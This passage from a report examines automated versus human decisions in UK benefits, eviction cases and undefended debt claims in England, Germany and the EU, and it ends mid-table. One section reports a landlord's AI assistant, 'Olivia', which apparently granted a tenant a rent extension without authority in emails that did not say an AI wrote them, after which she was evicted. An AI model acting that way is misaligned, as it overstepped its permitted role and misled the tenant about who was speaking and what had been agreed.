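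The women still won. The court held that DWP had acted irrationally by refusing to fix the problem, meaning that no reasonable minister could have struck the balance that way. Claimants rarely meet that standard, but this problem was predictable and might affect 85,000 people, who could do almost nothing to avoid it. It also discouraged work, which the scheme was supposed to encourage. Woods had turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have wiped out her benefit.

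DWP argued that a fix would damage the automated system. It said that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an official an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose was not persuaded. Paydays that fall on a weekend or bank holiday can be predicted years in advance, so a program could spot two similar wages and move one into the next period. She noted that DWP had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer". In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, Meers describes the case as a collision between automated processes and the realities of claimants' lives.

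The court left DWP to design the solution. According to a minister's answer in UK Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2020), the government had legislated by December 2020 to move a monthly wage into another assessment period in such cases. The change applied only to the future, and past cases took longer to resolve. In 2021 a tribunal upheld four decisions that gave a claimant no Universal Credit after two months' salary arrived in one period. The official report, Upper Tribunal (2023), records that the tribunal knew about the Johnson ruling but thought it could not help. In the Upper Tribunal's *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)*, a more senior judge set all four decisions aside as unlawful.

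### Why the next claimant lost

Sharon Pantellerisco worked 16 hours a week caring for her grandmother, at the minimum wage of £8.21 an hour. Her Universal Credit was subject to the benefit cap, a limit on the total a household can receive in benefits. The cap does not apply to people who earn at least 16 hours' pay a week at the minimum wage. She worked exactly those hours, but her employer paid her every four weeks.

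The regulations set the monthly threshold at a week's pay multiplied by 52 and divided by 12. A week's pay was £131.36, so she had to receive £569.23 a month. She was paid £525.44 every four weeks, which left her £43.79 short in 11 months out of 12. The cap then cost her about £490 a month. It would not have applied to a colleague who worked the same hours at the same rate but was paid monthly.

A High Court judge thought Pantellerisco's case was even stronger than Johnson's, but the Court of Appeal overturned his decision in *Pantellerisco & Ors v The Secretary of State for Work And Pensions* (2021). Lord Justice Underhill, who had also sat in Johnson's case, accepted that the effect was serious but thought the two cases were only superficially similar.

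Johnson was paid monthly, as the scheme assumed, but a bank holiday had pushed her wages into the wrong month. Moving them back would be consistent with monthly assessment. Pantellerisco was paid every four weeks, which did not match the monthly periods. To help her, DWP would have had to treat her as having received money that her employer had not yet paid. Ministers had deliberately chosen to count only money actually received, and both Houses of Parliament had approved the regulations. The judges thought an exception might make the system less reliable, and nobody had shown them a straightforward alternative.

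Automation had some influence, since a computer can take actual receipts directly from employers' reports. But Underhill said the real difficulty was departing from the principle of actual receipts, which went beyond automation. The case therefore does not establish that the requirements of automation can justify a harsh result. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), the charity that supported her claim, later quoted commentators who think the technical limits of automation still influence ministers and officials too much. The commentators may be right about how governments choose their rules, but those limits were not the main reason for this judgment.

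Johnson lost around £500 a year and won, while Pantellerisco lost about £5,400 a year and was unsuccessful, so the amounts at stake do not explain the different results. The court mainly asked whether a reasonable minister could have kept the rule, and it gives ministers a lot of freedom over social policy. This kind of review can catch an unintended flaw in a rule, but it protects people much less from a harsh result that follows from a deliberate choice.

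### Would a better rule be enough?

One could conclude that people like Ruth need a better rule and have little use for a human judge, since the main fixes are all arithmetic. A taper that took back only her excess earnings would cut her debt from £4,495.40 to £52. The Dutch parent would repay €270, and Johnson's wages would count in the right month. A machine could apply each of these formulas to everyone affected, including people who would never appeal.

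Human involvement also has a poor record of preventing harsh results. Dutch judges applied the all-or-nothing rule for years. Carer's Allowance already involves a lot of manual work, because its main computer system dates from 1997 and staff have to copy information between programs, but this did not soften the limit. The lack of automation is now delaying a gentler rule, since DWP says it cannot introduce a taper until it has better computers.

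But somebody has to discover that a rule needs changing. The Universal Credit computer did what the regulations required, and its output would not have shown that Johnson's payments were absurd. Four claimants and their lawyers had to prove it. The judges who helped them reviewed the rule itself, which is a different job from deciding every claim. A government could automate millions of routine calculations and still need independent courts with the power to strike down the rule behind them.

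New rules also take time. Nearly three years passed between Johnson's claim and the Court of Appeal's decision, and Ruth may wait longer for a taper. Until then, only a power to make exceptions could help someone who cannot pay. But such a power can be used inconsistently. Sayce describes a tribunal judge who averaged a carer's earnings over a full year and cancelled her debt, while other judges have read the same regulation differently. Carers cannot tell in advance whether they will lose their benefit by working an extra shift, so Sayce wants clearer limits on the discretion as well as more use of it.

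A sensible division would depend on whether the harsh result is predictable. If the same problem will affect thousands of people, as it did with Johnson's paydays, the government should change the rule and let the computer apply it. If the harm comes from facts that no form collects, such as a debtor's illness or a family crisis, a hardship clause is more useful, but someone has to look for those facts before recovery starts. Sayce recommended that DWP check for hardship before imposing its standard repayment plan, but the government accepted this only in part and still relies largely on carers to get in touch.

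A better formula can often remove most of the harm in benefit debts, but it helps less in eviction. With a taper, a small breach costs a small amount of money, but a court cannot take away a small part of someone's home because they owe £10 more than the mandatory arrears ground allows. The case for letting a judge refuse the order is therefore stronger in eviction.

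## Weighing the harm: what eviction does and what a hearing can change

When a tenant becomes poorer or homeless after an eviction, it is hard to tell how much of the harm the eviction caused. Most tenants who reach court have already lost work or fallen ill, and some would have ended up in a shelter even if the judge had let them stay. Anyone who simply compares evicted tenants with other renters will wrongly attribute all of the harm to the eviction.

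### Strict judges and lenient judges

In *Eviction and Poverty in American Cities*, Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) got around this problem by studying New York City and Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. In both places a computer assigns most eviction cases to courtrooms at random, and some judges order eviction more often than others. Tenants assigned to strict judges are therefore similar to those assigned to lenient ones, but more of them receive an eviction order. If they do worse afterwards, the extra orders are the likely reason.

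Suppose 10,000 tenants go before strict judges and 10,000 similar tenants go before lenient ones. The strict judges make 700 more eviction orders, and 24 more of their tenants enter a homeless shelter. Dividing 24 by 700 gives the effect of an order, a 3.4 percentage point rise in a tenant's chance of entering a shelter. The economists used a more elaborate version of this calculation. The method works only if strict judges affect tenants through eviction orders and not in some other way, such as by awarding landlords more money. The economists tested for this and found only weak links between a judge's strictness on eviction and other habits.

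They started with nearly a million cases from 2000 to 2016 and matched as many tenants as they could to records of wages, shelter stays, credit and hospital visits. These are their main estimates:

| Outcome | Effect of an eviction order | Compared with tenants who avoided one |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in an emergency shelter, first year | Up 3.4 percentage points | 0.9% of them did |
| Living at a new address, first year | Up 8.2 percentage points | 29.2% of them did |
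| Quarterly earnings, first year | Down $323 | About 7.5% lower |
| Quarterly earnings, second year | Down $613 | 14% lower |
| Hospital visits, first year (New York only) | Up 0.19 per person | 29% more |
| Hospital visits for mental health, first year (New York only) | Up 0.05 per person | More than double |

Over two years, the lost earnings come to about $3,700. Landlords claimed an average of around $2,000 from evicted tenants in Cook County and $4,600 in New York, so an eviction could cost a tenant about as much in wages as the debt that led to it. The damage to credit records lasted longer and was greater five or six years after the case than in the first year.

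Some expected harms did not show up. Evicted tenants did not move to poorer neighbourhoods, and the fall in employment was too small to distinguish from chance. A simple comparison with other renters would also have exaggerated the loss of earnings. In Cook County, evicted tenants earned roughly $1,600 a quarter less than similar renters who were not in court, but much of that gap existed before the eviction.

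These are the effects of a court order, which often does not lead to a lockout. The sheriff carried out about 26% of orders in Cook County, and city marshals carried out 31% in New York. Other tenants left first or reached an agreement with the landlord.

### Which tenants the estimates cover

The method measures the effect of eviction only on tenants whose result depended on which judge they were assigned, so it leaves out those whom every judge would have evicted. Collinson and colleagues also used a rougher method to estimate the effect on the average evicted tenant, and found smaller effects in the same direction.

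The best evidence of harm therefore concerns people like Tom, whose case a judge could decide either way. The estimates don't cover Maya, whom every judge would have to evict. Her eviction could do just as much damage, but this research can't show whether it would.

English tenants may also fare differently because councils have legal duties to help people who become homeless, though these duties may not reduce the number in temporary housing. New York guarantees shelter to single adults, and the estimated effect of eviction on homelessness was somewhat larger there than in Cook County, perhaps partly because more shelter was available.

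### Children and deaths

Just over half of eviction cases in Cook County involve households with children, who are not parties to the case. *The Effects of Eviction on Children* (Collinson, Dutz and colleagues, 2025) uses the same random assignment of judges to study these children. In the second year after the landlord went to court, eviction raised homelessness among children by 7.7 percentage points in Chicago and 5.1 in New York. In the first full school year, evicted children missed about four more days of school.

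Test scores in the lower grades barely changed, but eviction cut the share of older children who finished high school by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, from a base of 67.6%. This estimate is less certain than the homelessness figures. Only the New York result was statistically significant on its own. The researchers also could not see whether children who left the school district graduated, though those children would have to differ greatly from the rest to overturn the finding.

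The evidence that eviction causes deaths is weaker. *The impacts of rent burden and eviction on mortality* (Graetz, Gershenson and colleagues, 2024) followed about 6.6 million people who were renting in 2000. Mortality was 40% higher among those who later received an eviction judgment, and 19% higher among those whose landlord filed a case but did not get a judgment. The researchers adjusted for factors such as income and disability in 2000, but many of the evictions came years later. A tenant who developed cancer in 2009, stopped working and fell behind with the rent would add to the link between eviction and death even if the eviction had no effect on when she died. Illness leading to eviction is a serious possibility, because hospital visits in New York were already rising in the two years before landlords went to court.

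Studies of mental health have a similar weakness. *Exploring the association between housing insecurity and mental health among renters*, a systematic review, includes a survey of 14,548 Americans who were behind with their rent. Those who expected to lose their home within two months had 2.4 times the odds of depressive symptoms. Fear of eviction may cause depression, but depression can also make people more pessimistic, or less able to keep up with the rent.

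### The luck of the draw

Collinson's method works only because judges treat similar cases differently. A computer assigned the cases, and some tenants lost their homes because it sent them to one courtroom instead of another. In Cook County, a strict judge (90th percentile) ordered eviction about 7 percentage points more often than a lenient one (10th percentile). In New York, the gap between courtrooms was 6 points.

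This is a good argument for more consistency, and software that applied a single standard would remove the gap. But someone would have to choose the standard, and if they chose a harsh one, the software would apply it in every case.

The gap between judges is also fairly small. Around 65% of Cook County cases ended in an eviction order, and most cases would probably have ended the same way whichever judge heard them. This leaves less inconsistency for a machine to remove, and less room for a human judge to show mercy, than critics and defenders of judges might expect. However, eviction rates can hide disagreement, because two judges who each evict 65% of tenants might evict different people.

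Evidence from Philadelphia is harder to interpret. *How Eviction Court Governs* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) found that outcomes, delays and fees differed between judges there. But the study could not show that the court assigned cases at random, so some judges may have had harder cases.

### A few minutes in court

Most eviction hearings give a judge little chance to learn about the tenant. Collinson and colleagues report that the average hearing lasts a few minutes, although the study they cite dates from 2003. INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, describes a property manager with 63 cases listed one after another, which would take more than five hours at five minutes each.

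Landlords are also far more likely than tenants to have a lawyer. In Collinson's data, about 3% of tenants in Cook County and 1% in New York had one, compared with 75% of landlords in Cook County and at least 95% in New York. New York began funding lawyers for low-income tenants in 2017, after these records end, so its tenant figure is now out of date.

Many tenants never appear at their hearing. In North Carolina, a tenant who misses it loses automatically, INDY Week reports. A national rate is hard to establish because American public agencies have not collected eviction data systematically, as Ren (2024) notes in *Not All Eviction Cases are Alike*. Even in Philadelphia cases where both sides had a named lawyer, 18% ended in default if the two lawyers had not faced each other in the previous year, compared with 10% if they had done so at least six times. Tenants without lawyers probably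 default more often.

Ren studied 56,070 cases in Pierce County, Washington, and found that having a lawyer and responding to the summons were both linked to the outcome. Tenants who respond may have stronger cases, so a randomised trial is more informative. Seron, Van Ryzin and Frankel ran one in New York's housing court and published the results in 2001. The court gave final judgment against 22% of tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without.

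Two trials in Massachusetts by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy had mixed results. In one, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation by a lawyer kept their homes, compared with one-third of those who received only limited help. In the other, in a different court, the researchers found no significant difference. Where lawyers make a large difference, it is probably because they raise facts and defences that the judge would otherwise miss. England now funds free legal advice for anyone facing possession proceedings, including on the day of the hearing. That advice may matter more to Maya than whether the decision-maker is human.

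Judges also leave much of the outcome to the parties. In New York, about 35% of non-payment cases ended in an eviction order, and nearly two-thirds of the rest ended in a settlement. A judge approves these agreements, but they are often standard documents. Papamichalis and Ruane examined more than 220,000 agreements in Philadelphia and found that reusable templates accounted for the terms far better than the identity of the lawyers did. The templates covered payment plans, deadlines and the breaches that would trigger a lockout.

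Tenants facing eviction get some of the most individual attention from people who are not judges. In Cook County, the sheriff's social workers look for vulnerable tenants before an eviction. According to the Cook County Sheriff's Office's *2023 Sheriff Annual Eviction Report* (2024), they visit tenants at home and can arrange medical care, a nursing home or a shelter place. They learn things on those visits that a judge with a five-minute slot will not, but the court has already ordered the eviction.

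A rule that reserved possession orders for human judges would therefore protect very little individual judgment unless judges also had more time and tenants came to hearings with advice. It would not help people who leave under pressure before a landlord goes to court. *Eviction as a community health exposure*, an overview of the health research, suggests that these informal evictions may outnumber formal ones by as much as five to one.

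### What the rent account leaves out

A short hearing can still reveal something that changes the result, such as the damp in Maya's flat or a late benefit payment. The landlord may even have caused the arrears. Legal Aid of North Carolina describes a tenant, Totten, who lived with her disabled mother and her sister. The property manager ignored repair requests from Totten and the housing authority, which was helping to pay the rent. The authority then stopped its payments, and Totten received a notice for non-payment. The rent account would have shown that rent was missing, but not that the manager's neglect had led the authority to withhold it.

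Some evictions are unlawful because the landlord's paperwork is faulty. In *L.I.C. Assocs. I v. Brown* (2024), the North Carolina Court of Appeals overturned an eviction because the landlord's notice breached both the lease and federal law. The human judge who first heard the case had missed or misjudged the problem.

Software might well find some of these facts if it could read repair requests, benefit letters and leases. Facts that nobody has written down are harder to find, such as a landlord's spoken agreement to wait. A tenant may not realise that the agreement matters until somebody asks.

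### The promise from Olivia

In November 2026 Laura Mack, a tenant in Raleigh, North Carolina, had such an agreement in writing and still lost her home. WRAL News, a local broadcaster, examined her emails and broke the story, which Landymore (2026) summarised in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*. Mack owed nearly $4,000 to Colony Townhome Apartments. In an email signed in the company's name, she was asked when she could pay, and she offered to pay at the end of the month. The reply read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works."

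The exchange took place on 8 November, according to *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026), a newsletter article based on WRAL's reporting. Mack received an eviction notice on 16 November and lost her home on the 19th, 11 days before the agreed date. She says a leasing agent then told her that the company's AI assistant, Olivia, had written the emails and granted the extension by mistake. The company has not publicly confirmed this. It had told residents in December 2025 that an AI agent could answer questions about rent, but the emails to Mack did not say that one had written them. Mack went to court to reverse the eviction and was still fighting it on 2 December, according to *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026).

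The balance on Mack's account may have been accurate, but the important question was whether she still had time to pay. A court might have to decide whether a landlord is bound by a promise that its software generated in its name, and whether that promise stopped the eviction. The answer is not obvious, because an informal promise to accept late payment does not always bind a creditor.

A better hearing may not have saved her. North Carolina landlords need a court judgment to evict, and a tenant normally has ten days to appeal before the sheriff can act. If Colony followed that process, the court had probably ruled by about 9 November, when the promise was at most a day old or had not yet been made. This is an inference, because Landymore gives no date for a hearing. It suggests that somebody needs to check for new agreements just before an eviction as well as when the court makes the order.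 In England, Tom could ask a judge to suspend the bailiffs' warrant at that stage, but Maya could not.

A machine could have done that check too, because the promise was in the landlord's own email system. Olivia also mentioned a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, which might have supported a claim about repairs. In *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters*, Bisaha (2026) reported for NPR that more landlords now use chatbots to deal with tenants. Courts can therefore expect more disputes about agreements made through the software.

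### A scale of gravity

Briggs's list of grave matters includes the home, but it is little help with decisions that are not on it. The research on eviction suggests three questions about any decision: how long the harm is likely to last, whether a successful appeal could undo it, and who else would suffer.

The duration of the harm is the easiest part to estimate. Eviction affected earnings for about two years and credit for longer. The person making the estimate should assume the household has no savings, because nobody can tell from a claim form how close a family is to being unable to cope financially.

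An appeal can return money, but it helps a tenant much less once the landlord has let the flat to someone else, and it cannot give a child back a lost school year. In the United States, even a tenant who wins may have trouble renting again, because eviction filings are usually public and landlords use them to screen applicants.

Eviction also harms children, other adults in the home, and the taxpayers who fund shelters and hospitals. A judge should weigh the landlord's losses too. If a judge lets Tom stay and he never pays, his landlord could lose thousands of pounds with little chance of recovering it. But a landlord with several properties can usually absorb one bad debt more easily than a family can cope with losing its home.

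Here is how the scale might apply to some of the decisions discussed so far:

| Decision | How long the harm lasts | Can an appeal undo it? | Who else bears it? | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a refund for a second-hand kettle | Days | Yes, by ordering the refund | Almost nobody | Low |
| Demanding £4,495.40 from Ruth, in instalments | Months or years | Mostly, by returning the money | Her father, if she has to cut back on his care | Medium |
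| Making a suspended order against Tom | As long as he must keep to the conditions | Yes, while he still has the flat | His household, and a landlord who has to wait | Medium |
| Ordering Maya to leave in 14 days | Probably two years or more | Only if the appeal comes in time | Her household and public services | High |

A decision belongs in the top category if the harm could last more than a year and an appeal would probably come too late to undo it. The one-year limit is arbitrary, but a court or legislature needs some limit so that different people apply the scale the same way. Serious harm to children, who have no say in the case, should move a borderline decision up a level.

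The rating depends partly on the procedure. If Maya could stay in her flat until a judge had heard her appeal, a wrong order would do much less damage, and the rating might drop to medium. But landlords would lose more in unpaid rent, especially if tenants with no real defence appealed to gain time.

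## Debt claims nobody defends, and enforcement against those who cannot pay

Courts already decide most debt claims without a judge looking at them. These claims start low on the scale of gravity, because a court can usually correct a mistake by ordering the creditor to repay the money. But courts treat a defendant's silence as agreement, and the resulting order can let a creditor take wages, goods and sometimes a home.

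### A payment order in Germany

The local court in Stuttgart has used an automated system to issue payment orders for undisputed debts since 1 October 1982. A payment order is issued on the creditor's statement alone and becomes enforceable if the debtor does not object. Every other German state later adopted the system. The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million cases this way, according to the Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024).

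Suppose an online shop says that Jonas owes it €400. The shop enters the names, the amount and a brief description of the claim in an online form, and does not have to provide any evidence. It could use the same form to claim €400,000. The EU's official guide, the Europäisches Justizportal's *Europäischer Zahlungsbefehl*, says the court checks that the application is complete and was sent to the right court, but not whether Jonas owes the money. The legal publisher IWW describes the process as completely automated unless the court has to query the application. The payment order needs only the court's seal, not an official's signature.

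The order arrives in a yellow envelope marked with the date of delivery. Jonas then has two weeks to object. The envelope contains a form for this, and he doesn't need a lawyer or a reason. If he objects in time, the shop cannot enforce the order, and either side can ask for an ordinary court case.

If Jonas does nothing, the shop can apply for an enforcement order, stating whether he has paid anything in the meantime. On average, the Stuttgart court issues this second order 42 days after the original application. Jonas then has another two weeks to object, and an objection sends the case to a judge. However, Berlin's official guidance in FIM-Portal's *Mahn- und Vollstreckungsbescheid* warns that the shop can start enforcement before the judge rules. If he misses the second deadline too, the order is valid for 30 years, even though no one has checked the claim at any point. The shop can use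 it to send a bailiff or to seize part of his wages or bank balance, according to the welfare organisation Caritas' *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren*.

German law keeps some claims out of this process. A lender cannot use it for consumer credit if the interest rate is more than 12 percentage points above the official base rate, and nobody can use it against a debtor whose address is unknown. It also covers only money, according to the state of Bavaria's BayernPortal page *Dunning procedure; application for the issuance of an order for payment*. A machine can therefore order a tenant to pay rent arrears, but the landlord has to sue in the ordinary way to evict the tenant.

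### A default judgment in England

English courts reach a similar result through a different procedure. Suppose a roofing firm says that Carol, a self-employed cleaner, owes it £1,200. The firm sends its claim to a national processing centre, which issues 99% of money claims in England and Wales, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026). The centre posts the papers to Carol's last known address, and they legally count as delivered two working days later. She normally has 14 days to respond, or 28 if she first acknowledges the claim.

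If she does neither, the firm can ask for a default judgment, a judgment for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. When the claim is for a fixed sum, the court enters the judgment administratively and no judge considers the evidence. Unless Carol pays within a month, the judgment stays on a public register for six years, which can make it harder for her to borrow or rent a home.

Carol can ask a judge to cancel the judgment. The judge must do so if the court entered it too early, and may do so if she has a real prospect of defending the claim or there is some other good reason. She has to act promptly and pay a fee of around £300, unless her income is low enough for the court to reduce it. Jonas is better protected because the German court sends him a second notice, and he can object to it without having to persuade anyone.

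### How many claims go undefended

The county courts received 1,938,000 claims in 2025 and gave 1.2 million judgments, 93% of them by default. They held 54,000 trials. Legal Futures' *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (2026) reports 571,250 claims and 368,000 judgments from April to June 2026, both records, with default judgments at 94%. Defendants contested 82,000 claims in those three months and 12,000 went to trial, according to the Law Gazette.

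Much of the recent growth probably comes from private car parks, and the sums are small. The median judgment in 2025 was for little more than £500, according to register figures in Credit Connect's *County Court judgment volumes hit highest levels since 2019* (2026).

In Germany the automated process handles far more cases than ordinary litigation. The local courts of North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, handled 1,802,138 payment-order matters in 2025, according to the state justice ministry (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). The same courts received 211,809 ordinary civil cases (JM NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Zivilprozesssachen vor den Amtsgerichten*, 2026). Hesse had 614,987 payment-order matters and 76,891 ordinary cases (Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz, *Übersicht über den Geschäftsanfall in der ordentlichen Gerichtsbarkeit*,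 2026). Both states therefore had roughly eight payment-order matters for every ordinary case. Hesse's total has grown by 43% in two years, but this doesn't show that debt problems among its residents grew as much, because creditors apply in the state where they are based and one large debt collector can change a state's figures.

*Überschuldungsindex 2025*, an annual index of household debt problems (Mantseris, 2025), found that nationally, payment-order cases rose in 2024 for the second year running and the courts' enforcement work grew by 10%.

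The best-known American figures are older. The Pew Charitable Trusts reported in 2020 that debt claims in US state courts had grown from about 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and that more than 70% of debt lawsuits over the previous decade had ended in default judgments. Pew counted defaults as a share of lawsuits, while the Ministry of Justice counts them as a share of judgments, which makes the English rate look higher. As a share of all claims, the English figure for 2025 is about 58%. The comparison is still rough, because some judgments in 2025 came from claims made in 2024, and not every county court claim is about debt.

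### What silence means

Most people who get a payment order probably do owe the money. Šijanski and Barber call the German system one of the country's most successful automation projects and explain that it exists to avoid expensive lawsuits and hearings when debtors know what they owe. A hearing would cost the debtor money too, since the loser usually pays the fees. The roofing firm may be a small business that needs its £1,200 to pay wages, and it would wait months for a trial.

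A debtor's objection brings in a court. About a quarter of the civil cases that Bavaria's local courts finished in 2025 (27,147) had begun as payment orders, according to official statistics on the Verkündungsplattform Bayern. In 6,556 of them, the court had issued an enforcement order before the case reached a judge. Those debtors had missed or ignored the first deadline, but the second notice gave them another chance to be heard. Service-Portal Berlin advises creditors who expect an objection to skip the payment order and sue directly.

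When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can't tell why. Carol may have thrown the letter away because she knew she owed the money, or because she was afraid to open it. She may have moved. Parking companies get drivers' addresses from the vehicle licensing agency, so someone who hasn't updated that record could easily miss a claim. Or she may have read the letter and thought that phoning the roofer to complain about the leak counted as a response.

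Some defendants who fail to respond never received the court papers. In 2009 New York's attorney general sued to cancel an estimated 100,000 default judgments, alleging that a firm hired to deliver court papers had routinely failed to deliver them and then sworn that it had. The claims may also be unreliable. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took action against the country's two largest debt buyers for suing people over debts the companies could not substantiate.

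A model notice to debtors in REVOSax's *Hinweise des Gerichts*, published by the German state of Saxony, warns that the court does not check whether the claim is justified. It tells debtors to follow up any doubts, even about the interest, and to go through their contracts, invoices and bank statements at once. This leaves the checking to the person who may be least able to do it, while the creditor often pursues debts for a living. Private individuals made only about 15,000 of the 337,000 applications in Baden-Württemberg in 2023. Companies made 195,000, lawyers and debt collectors 112,000, and public authorities the rest.

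Even if only 5% of the English default judgments in 2025 were wrong, that would be about 56,000 judgments, slightly more than the number of trials held that year. The real error rate is unknown because nobody checks whether default judgments are correct.

Having judges decide default judgments again would be expensive, though perhaps less so than it sounds. At ten minutes each, the 1,118,000 default judgments of 2025 would take about 186,000 hours, or the full working time of some 120 judges. But judges would catch few errors if they had only the creditor's statement to read. It would be more useful to require creditors to upload the contract and the account records. Software could then do much of the checking, such as looking for debts that are too old to enforce, payments credited to the wrong account, or interest that the contract does not allow.

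Automating undefended debt claims would replace no check, whereas in eviction a machine might replace a judge who would have asked about the tenant's circumstances. Germany's software already examines whether an application is plausible while the creditor fills it in, but mainly to save the creditor from having the form sent back. The savings from automation could pay for more checks. The Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof, Bavaria's audit office, has complained that the state's payment-order court used far more staff than in 2004, although applications had fallen and the court processed more of them fully electronically. Some of those staff could look into doubtful claims.

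### What EU law requires a court to examine

Under a 1993 EU directive, an unfair term in a business's standard contract does not bind the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly held that national courts must examine such terms even if the consumer has not complained about them.

*Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) applied this to payment orders. Joaquín Calderón Camino had borrowed €30,000 to buy a car and missed payments. The bank asked a Spanish court for a payment order under a contract that charged 29% interest on late payments. The judge thought this was too high and cut it to 19%, although the borrower had not objected. The Court of Justice held that a judge must be able to examine the term at this stage if the necessary facts are available. It also held that the judge could not lower the rate and had to refuse to apply the term, because lenders would have little reason to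 write fair contracts if the worst a court could do was reduce an unfair rate to an acceptable one.

Germany's ban on payment orders for high-interest credit would not by itself have blocked one for this loan. The ban depends on the ordinary cost of the credit, which was under 9% a year, and the unfair term applied only to late payments. To find that term, a person or a machine would have had to read the contract, which creditors do not have to provide in the German process.

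A payment order can still comply with EU law if a court examines the contract later. In *Finanmadrid* (2016), court officials in Spain issued payment orders and had no power to consider unfair terms. The Court held that the judge enforcing such an order must be able to consider them. In *SPV Project 1503* (2022), it took a similar view of Italian orders that had become final because the debtor had not objected. These rulings leave room for automated payment orders, provided a court can review the terms before enforcement is complete. The German process probably does not always meet this standard, because German law generally stops a debtor who ignored both notices from raising older objections afterwards.

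English judges have a comparable duty under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, but only if the court has enough material to decide whether a term is fair. In a default judgment for a fixed sum, usually the court has no such material and no judge reviews the claim.

The Court of Justice is stricter when a home is at stake. Mohamed Aziz had borrowed €138,000 against his family home in Catalonia and stopped paying in 2008. Spanish law let the bank sell the home without any court checking whether the loan terms were fair. Aziz could challenge the terms in a separate case, but the judge there could not stop the eviction, and he had lost the home by the time that case was under way. In *Aziz* (2013) the Court held that this breached the directive, because money paid afterwards does not adequately protect someone who has lost the family home.

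*Kušionová* (2014) concerned a Slovak lender that could auction a borrower's home over a €10,000 loan without first going to court. The Court did not forbid such sales, but said that losing a home puts a family in a particularly vulnerable position and that a judge must be able to suspend the sale while examining the contract. In *GR REAL* (June 2025), another Slovak auction had gone ahead although the owners had asked a court to suspend it, and the company that bought the home then sued to evict them. The Court held that the owners could still rely on the directive against the buyer. It also held that if a sale goes through despite a pending request to stop it and signs of an unfair term, the owners must have a way to get the sale annulled.

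The courts can therefore check a car loan much less than a mortgage before enforcement begins, but they must still check it. None of these cases involved software that could read a contract, and whether such software could do part of the examination remains open.

### A private court for health insurers

In the Netherlands, a private online arbitration company called e-Court took over debt rulings on a large scale. Software did much of the work on its decisions. Health insurers sent it claims for unpaid premiums, relying on a clause in their standard policies. The customer received a letter and had a month to choose a state court instead. If she ignored the letter, e-Court ruled on the claim, and the insurer then asked a state court for permission to enforce the ruling.

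In January 2018 the magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer*, the journalism group Investico and an organisation of Dutch legal advisers strongly criticised e-Court. They said that debtors often failed to understand that they could choose a state court, and that outsiders could not see who had decided a case or how. They also doubted whether anyone had checked the insurers' terms for fairness. E-Court answered that a human arbitrator was responsible for each ruling and that its fees were lower than the state's. The point about fees deserves some weight, because the debtor ends up paying them.

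Until then, the state courts had allowed enforcement after a limited check. They now put new requests on hold and planned to ask the Supreme Court how closely they had to examine e-Court's rulings. The insurers stopped sending cases, and e-Court seems to have run out of work before the Supreme Court could answer.

A clause in a compulsory insurance policy, followed by a month of silence, falls well short of the informed consent that Vos would require. But the state courts could still act, because a private ruling is worth little until a court allows its enforcement. If a state court's own software had made the same rulings, the creditor would not have needed permission from an outside judge.

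### What a computer can work out during enforcement

A judgment doesn't collect the money, so if Carol doesn't pay, the roofing firm has to start enforcement. Most judgments don't get that far in the county court. It issued 134,000 warrants for taking goods in 2025, about one for every eight default judgments, although this excludes creditors who used High Court enforcement agents instead. The number of warrants had fallen by 37% in a year. The Ministry of Justice warns that a few large creditors drive these figures and could return to enforcement, since they have six years to enforce a judgment.

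Computers are well suited to some parts of enforcement. In Germany, a single person with no dependants could keep the first €1,555 of monthly take-home pay in the year from July 2025, plus 30% of most earnings above that. If such a person took home €2,000 a month, a creditor could take 70% of the €445 above the threshold, or €311.50. The employer can read this figure from a table. The table does not account for unusual needs, such as the cost of an illness, but a court can raise the protected amount to cover them.

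In Britain, the DWP uses a similar table to recover benefit debts from wages without a court order. Ruth, the carer who owes £4,495.40, takes home £205 a week. At the standard rate for her pay, her employer would deduct 5%, or £10.25 a week. She could manage that amount, but the deductions would last more than eight years.

A court also starts with arithmetic when it sets instalments. Suppose Carol admits the debt and has a monthly income of £1,600 and expenses of £1,540. She could pay £60 a month and clear a judgment of £1,478 in 25 months. In England a court official can set this rate without a hearing, and either side can then ask a judge to reconsider it. The judge might have to decide a question that arithmetic can't settle, such as whether £90 a month for her son's football is a reasonable expense.

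The UK tax authority has added a human step to a process it could have run almost entirely by computer. In 2025 it began to revive a power to take tax debts directly from people's bank accounts. The debt must be at least £1,000, and the authority must leave at least £5,000 in the person's accounts. Software could apply both limits, but the authority has promised to visit every debtor in person first, to confirm that they owe the money and find out whether they are vulnerable.

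German bailiffs rely increasingly on data. Mantseris notes that if a debtor does not appear to declare their assets, the bailiff can request the information from public authorities. The bailiff can find a bank account or an employer more efficiently this way than by questioning a reluctant debtor, but will not learn from the records that the debtor stayed away because of depression.

Some enforcement decisions have to be made on the doorstep. An English enforcement agent collecting an ordinary civil debt may not force their way into a home on a first visit, and must not take goods if a child or a vulnerable person is the only one there. Somebody has to see who opens the door and judge whether they are vulnerable, which a computer that schedules the visit cannot do.

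### How a £1,200 debt grows

Suppose Carol never answers the roofing firm's claim. Because the resulting judgment is for more than £600 and does not come from a regulated credit agreement, the firm can move it to the High Court and use private enforcement agents. The table shows what happens if she cannot pay at any stage. It uses approximate court costs and the fee scale for enforcement agents introduced in 2014, excluding VAT.

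| Stage | What it adds | What Carol owes |
|---|---|---|
| The roofer's bill | – | £1,200 |
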